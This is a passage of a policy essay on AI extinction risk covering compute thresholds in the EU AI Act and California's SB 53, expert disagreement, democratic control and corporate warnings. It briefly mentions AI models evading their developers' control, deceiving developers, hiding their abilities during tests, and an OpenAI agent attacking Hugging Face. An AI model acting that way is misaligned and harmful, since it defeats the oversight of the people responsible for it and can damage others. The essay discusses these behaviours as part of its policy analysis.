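Legislators want to identify dangerous models early, ideally before anyone trains them. Computing power is a convenient measure because developers plan it in advance. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition, multiplication or other calculation on numbers with a decimal point.

The EU's AI Act relies on two thresholds for training computation. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk because of its abilities or impact. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, according to the European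 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The consolidated text of 27 July, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still includes the 10^25 threshold.

California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than that amount of computation. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, shows that state officials must recommend any changes to this definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

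Developers can estimate the total from their hardware or from the design of the model, and the European Commission (2025) covers both methods in an annex to its guidelines. Researchers often use a rule of thumb based on the design:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. When the model makes a prediction during training, each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

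Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10^25.

| Legal threshold | 70 billion parameters (6.3 × 10^24) | 400 billion parameters (3.6 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model: 10^23 | Above | Above |
| EU, presumed systemic risk: 10^25 | Below | Above |
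| California, frontier model: 10^26 | Below | Below |

The smaller model would cross the European threshold for systemic risk if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. The larger model would cross California's threshold at about 42 trillion tokens. The rule used for these estimates covers only the main training run, and it overstates the total computation for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, so a developer can cross the threshold after the main run has ended.

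The think tank Brookings wrote that no existing model met California's threshold, and that the threshold was "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. The example shows that the second claim cannot be right for a model with 400 billion parameters, whose training run is below the threshold by a factor of less than three.

### What the number leaves out

The total computing power used to train a model does not indicate who owns the model, what it is for or who profits from it. A public laboratory's model for medical research and an advertising company's model for selling shoes would be in the same class if training them took the same amount of computing power. Swyngedouw describes something similar when he calls carbon dioxide a fetish.

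The thresholds can also look more scientific than they are, since someone who sees only the final figures may mistake the result of bargaining for a measurement of danger. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, lawmakers narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. They raised the annual revenue above which a developer faces the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

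Another change fits the post-political account less well. Earlier drafts let the state's attorney general revise the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the final version, the Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. Lawmakers therefore kept control of the technical definition, so voters as well as lobbyists can influence it.

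Computing power also plays a different part in policy from carbon dioxide. Every tonne of the gas adds to warming, so cutting the total is a sensible aim. Training operations harm the climate only through the electricity they use, and they do not themselves make a model dangerous. Their number is a rough indication of what a model can do, and better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. The AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when such improvements make it out of date. Both laws use the number of operations to decide which developers have extra duties, much as a weight limit determines which lorries need an inspection, and neither tries to reduce the total. Most people have never heard of this measure, so it is an unlikely focus for public fear, and Swyngedouw's term "quilting point" hardly suits it.

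### Duties that fall on developers

In *Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty and Engaging the AI Hyperpharmakon*, Braun and Zanotti (2026) argue that calls for regulation present AI as a "singular, autonomous force" without identifying who is behind it. Their examples are an EU plan for AI investment and a United Nations report on governing AI for humanity. The criticism may fit such documents, but not the AI Act or SB 53, which both impose duties on developers.

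In Europe, a company that provides a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Above the higher threshold, the company must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These risks include the loss of human control, as Xinhua notes in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act can cover even models used only inside the company.

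Companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must decide who on their staff oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). A risk owner here is someone who has to manage a risk, and need not own shares in the company.

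The wording of SB 53 is a good test of the argument about grammar. The law treats both the developer and the model as actors. It defines a catastrophic risk as one to which "a frontier developer's development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" would materially contribute. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does something from a short list, including "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

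Large developers in California must publish a plan for managing such risks and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a developer with revenue of $500 million. The EU can fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, and can restrict a model's access to the market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect in August 2026.

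These duties leave a good deal out. SB 53 requires developers to report and manage risks but, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, does not make them liable for harm that others later do with their models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and although the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary from 2027, it will be anonymized. Officials will know which company was involved, but the public may read only that a frontier model deceived its developer. Such a summary would be a clearer example of hiding a system's makers than most of the sentences Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote.

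Neither law questions private ownership of the most powerful models. SB 53 comes closest, with a provision for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for research. The provision shows that people can raise the question of ownership once they think of computing power as machines that somebody has bought, rather than as a number of operations. So far, though, the law only sets up a consortium to plan the cluster.

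### A few companies and billions of emitters

Brookings estimates that SB 53, a state law, covers five to eight companies. Brookings also says that no existing model crosses the law's threshold, but both claims can be true because the law also covers a company that has started a large enough training run. The estimate does not measure these companies' share of the world's computing power. The wider AI business is much larger. Xinhua reports that more than 180 organizations have signed a separate European code on informing people about AI-generated content.

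Billions of people cause carbon dioxide emissions, and even the richest 7 percent, whom Malm and Hornborg singled out, numbered more than 400 million. A speaker who blames "carbon dioxide" may be unable to list everyone involved. The companies building frontier AI are few enough to list in one sentence, and a regulator can write to each of them, so an extinction warning that mentions no one is harder to excuse.

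The contrast depends partly on where people look in the chain of causes. Fewer companies extract coal, oil and gas than burn them, so a campaigner against fossil fuels can also name specific companies. The companies that train AI, in turn, rely on chipmakers, investors, governments and paying customers. Anyone who blames a handful of chief executives for the whole danger repeats, on a smaller scale, what Žižek objects to in populism, because others could replace them and would face the same pressure to compete. Blaming the companies is still more useful than blaming the machine, since a government can fine a company or take it into public ownership.

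The small number of companies that regulators have to watch may grow if better methods and hardware allow more developers to build dangerous models. Some of those models would be below the threshold. In the opening findings of SB 53, the legislature already states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

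## Expert knowledge and the decision about what to do

In the fourth step of the argument about AI, the remedy comes to look like a technical problem, and the decision passes to those who understand the machines. This step combines three questions:

- **Likelihood:** how probable is the harm, and how far would each possible measure reduce it?
- **Tolerance:** how high a probability should people accept, given what they hope to gain?
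- **Authority:** who may expose others to the danger, or forbid them to create it?

Suppose engineers find that a new aircraft wing will fail once in ten million flights. Passengers and people living under the flight path may still disagree about whether that is safe enough, and no test of the wing can show whether an airline should be allowed to fly over a town that has refused permission. Engineers' training gives their opinions on these questions no extra weight.

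### How far AI researchers disagree

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI is one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. Participants estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ..." of our species. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analysed the 1,321 answers to this question. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, and the full range was 0 to 100 percent.

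Anyone who summarizes these answers in one number has to choose between the median, which counts each researcher equally, and the mean, which gives more weight to the minority who are very worried. It is also unclear what the participants had in mind, because the question has no time limit, combines extinction with disempowerment, and doesn't specify what governments will do in the meantime. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists another round of the survey in 2024, with results "coming soon".

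Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change experts' forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median estimates of when AI would reach human level differed by more than 69 years, depending on whether they were asked about AI doing most human jobs or fully automating labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer forecasts, collected from AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years. The experts answered it for two scenarios, one in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

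| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These medians do not show how far the experts differed, and a catastrophe on this scale could leave most of humanity alive.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reduce disagreement that came only from misunderstanding. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds, and showed them one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continued. The 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent describes uncertainty about the average, and individual experts could differ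 much more. The average is much higher than the figures in the table mainly because "catastrophic" here included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

People who have worked at the leading laboratories also disagree about the risk of extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several personal estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the risk above 10 percent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

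The condition in Williams's estimate shows that likelihood is only partly a technical matter. To estimate the probability of extinction, a researcher has to predict whether governments will act and companies will slow down. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants gave lower figures because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws in time. Computer scientists have no special training in predicting what legislatures do, so political scientists, historians and trade unionists can contribute even to estimates of likelihood.

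### The comparison with climate science

Climate scientists have much firmer knowledge of their subject than AI researchers have of AI catastrophe. They can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, explain how it traps heat, and compare their models with more than a century of temperature records. In 2021 the IPCC called it unequivocal that humans had warmed the planet, and estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would probably cause 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius of warming. AI researchers have no comparable record, because nobody has observed an AI system take permanent control of a society.

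The contrast is smaller for the worst outcomes. Scientists agree about the cause of warming, but they have no measured probability that it will end civilization, which also depends on wars, harvests and governments. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that researchers sometimes rank AI above climate change as a threat to human survival because they know less about it. A scenario in which AI kills everyone is hard to rule out when there are few data to test it against. Their warning about ranking risks is fair, but it doesn't show that the risk from AI is small.

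### Can a theory about consensus apply?

Swyngedouw's complaint that politicians go straight from climate facts to policy fits AI poorly, because AI researchers don't agree on the facts. Their estimates of the risk run from 0 to 70 percent, so a minister cannot honestly say that science requires a particular AI policy.

Rancière's idea of consensus is harder to rule out, because this kind of consensus can exist even when experts disagree strongly about the risk, as long as everyone takes for granted that only experts should judge it. One researcher may put the risk at 1 percent and another at 70 percent, yet both may assume that the debate is about those percentages. In the AI Safety Board example, the secretariat would still file the workers' report under labour complaints.

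Politicians can also claim a consensus that does not exist. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction to the United Nations General Assembly and described it as an "expert consensus". The signatories had not agreed on how large the risk was, and many other researchers thought it was negligible.

Chatbots may now give the public a similar impression. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, and answers varied less among newer models than among older ones. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models probably reflect an average of what people have written, and may convey a consensus that humans do not have.

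Researchers may be closer to agreement on policy than on probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If so, they reached similar policies from very different estimates, which is possible because the decision also depends on how much risk a person will tolerate. Someone who would accept at most a 1 percent chance of extinction does not need to know whether the true figure is 5 or 50 percent. At least half of the researchers in the 2023 survey answered 5 percent or more, so on their estimates the risk is already too high for this person. Someone who would accept a 20 percent chance has to know which researchers are right.

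### Two conditions for lifting a ban

Disagreement among experts usually favours those who are already building a technology, because governments wait for clearer evidence before they restrict it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, would reverse this by preventing development while scientists disagree. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would remain at least until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

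The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The blogger Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64 percent of respondents in the organizers' polling agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo.

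The condition about scientific consensus leaves experts to judge how likely failure is and, to some extent, how much risk is tolerable. Scientists can estimate how often a method of control would fail, but to call it "safe" they also have to decide what failure rate is low enough. The statement doesn't specify which scientists count. Computer scientists at AI companies know the systems best, but their employers would profit from a favourable verdict. A wider group that included economists and psychologists would have fewer such ties but would know less about the systems.

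The public buy-in condition gives the public a veto that no scientific result could override. This departs from the fourth step, since experts could keep the ban in place but could not lift it on their own. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organizers make a point about authority when they object that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes a departing Anthropic employee who put the same point more bluntly in September 2026, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

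Yet "buy-in" is a weak form of control. People usually seek it for a plan they have already made, and here the public can only accept or refuse. The statement does not specify whether a poll, an election or a referendum would measure buy-in, or whether Americans could give it on behalf of Nigerians. It also does not specify who should own a superintelligence if both conditions were met. Mouffe would want voters to choose between rival plans, such as a private project, a public project, an international project and a permanent ban. The statement leaves room for this because its two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a legislature could add others.

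*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, which would rule out even the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's executive council, and other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly.

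Their argument shows how much the decision depends on how much risk people will tolerate. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and they call that chance "unacceptable". The second claim does not follow from the first. They support it by pointing out that societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for instance in the nuclear industry. This is a good argument, and any citizen can assess it without knowing how to train a model. They also admit that a halt would sacrifice useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian rule. They make this political judgement openly, but they give control of the result to a council on which most of the world would have no seat. Their plan gives public buy-in a much smaller place than the statement it builds on does.

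### Values inside the definition of risk

Cremer and Kemp find political judgements at an earlier stage, in how scholars define existential risk. They criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the transhumanist view that there is value in going beyond the present human form, the total utilitarian aim of the largest possible sum of well-being, and the strong longtermist view that effects on the distant future often matter most in choosing what to do now.

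The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. On this definition, a peaceful and equal society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, though many people would call it a success. A researcher who uses this definition to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe has therefore already made a judgment about which futures are worth having.

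Cremer and Kemp therefore propose studying the probability and causes of extinction or global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. A definition limited to extinction and permanent loss of human control avoids most of their objection, though people can still disagree about what counts as control.

They also show that an estimate of risk does not determine the remedy. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk over the next century and recommends research on making advanced AI safe. Someone who shared his estimate could equally well recommend a halt to development, an option that Cremer and Kemp complain scholars in the field rarely considered. Their complaint is now dated, since Scher and colleagues and tens of thousands of signatories have called for a halt.

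Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to examine proposed policies and a wider group of ordinary people to approve them. They argue that the people who bear a risk should choose whether to take it, and that diverse groups make better judgements than uniform ones. They also expect voters to stop extreme measures that a small group of theorists might accept, such as sacrificing a billion living people to make a vast future slightly more likely.

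The claim about diverse groups is the weakest. It relies partly on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the individually best ones. But everyone in that model ranks solutions by the same standard, whereas people who disagree about AI often have different standards. The public is also sometimes less worried than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median member of the public gave a 35 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62 percent. Citizens might still tolerate less risk than experts do, but they would first need to hear why experts think the risk is higher.

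The argument from fairness does not depend on whether citizens judge well. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted thought that AI users and the general public were most vulnerable to AI risks, and that developers and governments were most responsible for addressing them. The people with the most power over the risk therefore have less reason to reduce it than the people exposed to it.

### Rational agreement or lasting conflict

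Citizens' assemblies are popular among deliberative democrats, who have been strongly influenced by Habermas's theory. Habermas holds that a person who makes a serious assertion implicitly claims that it is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by norms the people affected could accept. Someone who relies on threats, status or hidden motives instead of better arguments is acting strategically.

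Critics can use these three tests against extinction warnings. They may say that the idea of a superintelligent machine depends on a confused view of the mind, that company heads who warn about AI stand to profit from it, and that a few rich countries are setting norms for everyone else. The objection about the mind is weak, since the attack on Hugging Face did the same damage whether or not OpenAI's agent had a mind. A financial interest is a reason to check a speaker's claims, but it doesn't make them false or insincere. The objection about norms is stronger, because workers in Kenya who labelled data for ChatGPT had no say in the rules for the technology they helped to build. But that objection is about who has the authority to set the rules, and someone who thinks extinction is likely could accept it entirely.

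Republican political thinkers, who value citizens taking an active part in governing themselves, have a related objection to talk of the "common good". Governments and companies all say that AI should serve it, then move directly to detailed rules without an open debate about what it is. In the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, for example, a small number of representatives settled the main disputes in closed meetings, although they represented elected politicians and the European Parliament later voted on the text. Swyngedouw criticizes a similar leap in climate policy, but the leap he describes starts from a fact rather than a value.

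Mouffe could agree with much of this criticism but not with Habermas's remedy, which is to remove pressure and deception from public discussion so that people can reach agreements they could all accept for good reasons. He allows majority votes when time runs out, but treats them as pauses in a continuing discussion. Mouffe distrusts this ideal because some disagreements, such as the one between the shareholder and the translator over acceptable odds, would remain even after a perfect discussion. If an assembly then announced a rational consensus, the loser would appear unreasonable as well as outvoted.

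Habermas and Mouffe are each right about part of the problem. The better argument and evidence should settle whether a model can deceive its testers, as Habermas hopes. But there may be nothing further to discover about how much risk to tolerate or who should have the authority to decide, and Mouffe's open contest between lasting opponents is a more honest way to handle those questions.

### What specialists could decide

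The case for leaving AI to specialists is that AI is complicated and may become dangerous quickly. Members of parliament cannot tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test, and a public debate takes months. Democracies already let specialists license medicines and inspect reactors, and few voters would prefer to do this work themselves.

Keeping specialists to the questions they can answer is difficult. In *From Technocracy to Democracy*, Unver argues that the AI Act fails to do this for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that follows official technical standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. European standards bodies write these standards, mostly through industry representatives and technical experts, while civil society groups often lack the money to take part. In writing the standards, these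 bodies also decide how much risk is acceptable and how much human oversight is enough.

This is the clearest case of the fourth step in AI policy, but extinction warnings did not cause it. The EU had long used the same method for ordinary products such as toys and machinery.

Under democratic control, a legislature could start by setting the limits and saying openly who will bear the remaining risk. Specialists would test models against those limits and publish the full range of their estimates, including dissenting ones and the political assumptions behind them. Opposition parties could have a budget to hire their own experts, and outsiders such as the graders in the AI Safety Board example could submit evidence. Each new parliament would be free to change the limits.

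Urgency is a better reason for letting specialists stop a model than for letting them approve one. Specialists could have the power to halt a dangerous training run within hours, with the halt expiring after perhaps 90 days unless the legislature confirmed it. The legislature could take longer to decide whether to permit a much more powerful system, because a wrong approval might be impossible to reverse. A wrong halt could be lifted, although patients might die waiting for a treatment it had delayed.

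A numerical limit on risk would not be enough. When experts' estimates range from 0 to 70 percent, no honest board could certify that a model has less than a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. Legislators would also have to decide what happens when the risk is unknown. They could require companies to prove that a system is safe or the government to prove that it is dangerous, and while estimates vary this widely, that choice would probably decide most cases.

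National control also gives people abroad no say. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Those who lost access could not vote the government out. An expert could estimate how much danger the suspension averted, but could not say whether it was fair to decide access by nationality.

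## Warnings from the companies that build AI

Swyngedouw's sixth trait of climate populism is that people address their demands to elites, who adopt the warning and stay in charge. The oil company BP is a good example. Scientists and environmentalists had been warning about the climate for years when BP's chief executive, John Browne, accepted in a 1997 speech that the danger was serious enough to act on. In 2000 BP adopted a sunburst logo and the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", but it kept investing mostly in oil and gas.

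Leaders of AI companies also warn about their own product, but some were worried before they had a company. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a record of an October 2013 discussion in which Dario Amodei and others debated superintelligence strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on the subject. Amodei did not yet work in the technology industry. He later joined OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. Gramsci's "passive revolution", in which leaders absorb pressure from below, therefore describes BP better than Anthropic, where people who had raised the alarm became part of the elite.

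*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) fits the sixth trait more closely. In it, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They explained that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so members of one elite were asking another for help, and their request would leave both in place.

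### The case against the warners

A company that warns its product might overpower humanity is also telling customers that the product is extremely capable. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (January 2026) introduced Amodei in one sentence as both the architect of the leading AI system for business and a man warning of damage to civilization. Quartz thought the essay containing this warning also read as a "positioning statement".

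In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the broader accusation that AI's builders have used the prospect of catastrophe to present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians". By this reasoning, they have to keep building because someone less careful would otherwise get there first. Since every company can say this about its rivals, "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness", leaving no time for a pause or a public decision. O'Sullivan also thinks safety teams give their employers moral cover, because ordinary regulation looks trivial beside research on preventing extinction.

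O'Sullivan's best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, Altman returned, and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the companies drop their talk of saving humanity when it threatens profits. The episode shows that the board had less power than OpenAI's staff and main investor. It is weaker evidence that the warnings were insincere, since someone who sincerely feared commercial pressure would have expected much the same outcome.

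Critics also accuse the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A large company may welcome an expensive rule because it harms small competitors far more. A safety programme that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20 percent of the revenue of one with sales of $50 million.

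In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for state laws that he said were harming start-ups. Anthropic had recently endorsed one state law, California's SB 53. The charge fits that law badly because it exempts companies below a revenue threshold from its main duties, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted in his reply.

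Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better version of the charge. He believes Amodei is sincere, but observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. A general speed limit would also tend to preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it took effect.

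These accusations are hard to reconcile. O'Sullivan thinks the role of guardian calls for "minimal regulation", but regulatory capture requires regulation. A company might want light duties for itself and high barriers for newcomers, but SB 53 does the opposite.

The critics also want different things. Sacks, like the investor Marc Andreessen, wants fewer restrictions on AI companies. Karpf wants the government to impose rules and hold companies liable for harm. O'Sullivan suggests public or cooperative ownership of important computing resources, and would consider requiring developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it. Mouffe would see these as opposed projects, even though the people behind them are all suspicious of Anthropic.

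### What a motive can settle

Alexander replies that people without a stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Seventy-two percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

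Alexander counts Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as independent experts. But Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to speak freely, so he is a better example of someone who gave up a position to warn people. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried, so a financial stake in AI does not always lead people to warn about it.

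Alexander calls the theories about corporate motives "clearly false". His evidence refutes the idea that companies invented the fear to sell their products, but it does not rule out that they sometimes exploit it. Someone who has sincerely feared AI since 2013 can still prefer the rules that suit their company, which is roughly what Karpf believes about Amodei.

Motive matters mainly when listeners cannot check a warning themselves and have to decide how much to trust the person who gives it. Probability theory gives a rule for this:

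odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of this warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of this warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener puts the chance that the danger is real at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If an executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger is real, the listener should stay at 10 percent, because the warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. If a researcher who loses money by speaking is three times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it is not, the researcher's warning raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. Ten more warnings from the researcher's friends should add less than ten independent ones, because friends influence one another. Someone who can examine what OpenAI's agent did to Hugging Face has evidence that does not depend on anybody's motives.

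### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the popular complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The first premise of this Distraction Argument is that such talk has four effects. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from present harms.

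Every part of the first premise is empirical. Each requires evidence that something happens and that talk of extinction causes it.

| Claimed effect | Does it happen, according to Swoboda and colleagues? | Does talk of extinction cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment rose: funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence that it does; ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation |
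| Executives dominate policy debates and advocate self-regulation | Executives are prominent, but so are academics, politicians and civil society groups | Probably not, since they already had power and money |
| Companies frame debate around future risks | Little evidence of a consistent pattern | Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using contracts to stop staff warning regulators, which suggests a different strategy |
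| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Not in the examples: California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | He vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk |

The second premise is also largely empirical, because it depends on whether attention to one risk takes attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues think it often does not, since a law against present harms can also reduce future ones. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent extinction.

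They conclude that the argument's claims are largely unsupported. This is a fair judgement of the evidence they found, but they rely on a few examples for each claim, and a lack of evidence for a causal effect does not show that there is none. Their California example is also dated, because the governor signed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk, a few months after they wrote. Critics would still have to show that legislators gave less attention to present harms as a result.

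Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Readers who discount Amodei's warnings because of his job have the same reason to discount this paper, although they can check its premises themselves.

Swoboda and colleagues also point out that companies would take a considerable risk if they used fear to avoid regulation, because a worried public usually wants more regulation. This is a good reply to O'Sullivan's claim that the role of guardian calls for minimal regulation. It doesn't address the charge of regulatory capture, since a company that wants to shape the rules can benefit when the public demands them.

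### Fossil fuel companies and doubt

Executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. Exxon's scientists made largely accurate forecasts of global warming from the late 1970s onwards, but the company later funded organizations that told the public the science was too uncertain to justify strong action. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group that included BP until the 1990s, also spread doubt about the science and opposed mandatory cuts in emissions.

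This difference exists partly because danger and usefulness are more closely connected in AI. Warming the planet does not make petrol more useful to buyers, so an oil company that warned about warming could expect little commercial benefit unless it also had a cleaner product or image to sell. An AI agent that finds unknown flaws in software can help a security team repair them or a criminal exploit them, so its maker can advertise the ability and warn about it at the same time. A warning from an AI company is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than a similar warning from Exxon in 1990 would have been.

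Not all AI companies issue such warnings, however. LeCun plays down the danger, Andreessen has called claims about it incorrect, and Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement. If warnings were clearly good for business, more investors and executives from rival companies would presumably issue them too.

A public warning also gives a company's opponents evidence to use against it. Exxon publicly cast doubt on climate change, so journalists and lawyers had to find its internal documents to show what it knew, whereas Anthropic's critics can quote its chief executive. A legislator who wants to restrict Anthropic can start with the dangers its leaders have acknowledged and argue only about the remedy.

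### Coxon, Hubinger and the dispute over who decides

In the autumn of 2026, people inside the companies began to disagree publicly about the remedy. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on the early training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Coxon, who still owned equity in OpenAI, said that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic and that the builders' fear was "not a marketing stunt".

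Coxon also predicted systems that could "hack anything" and revolutionize any field overnight, according to Tom's Hardware. These claims are about as strong as any an advertisement could make, but Coxon had just given up his shares. Making the product sound powerful therefore does not by itself show that a speaker wants to sell anything.

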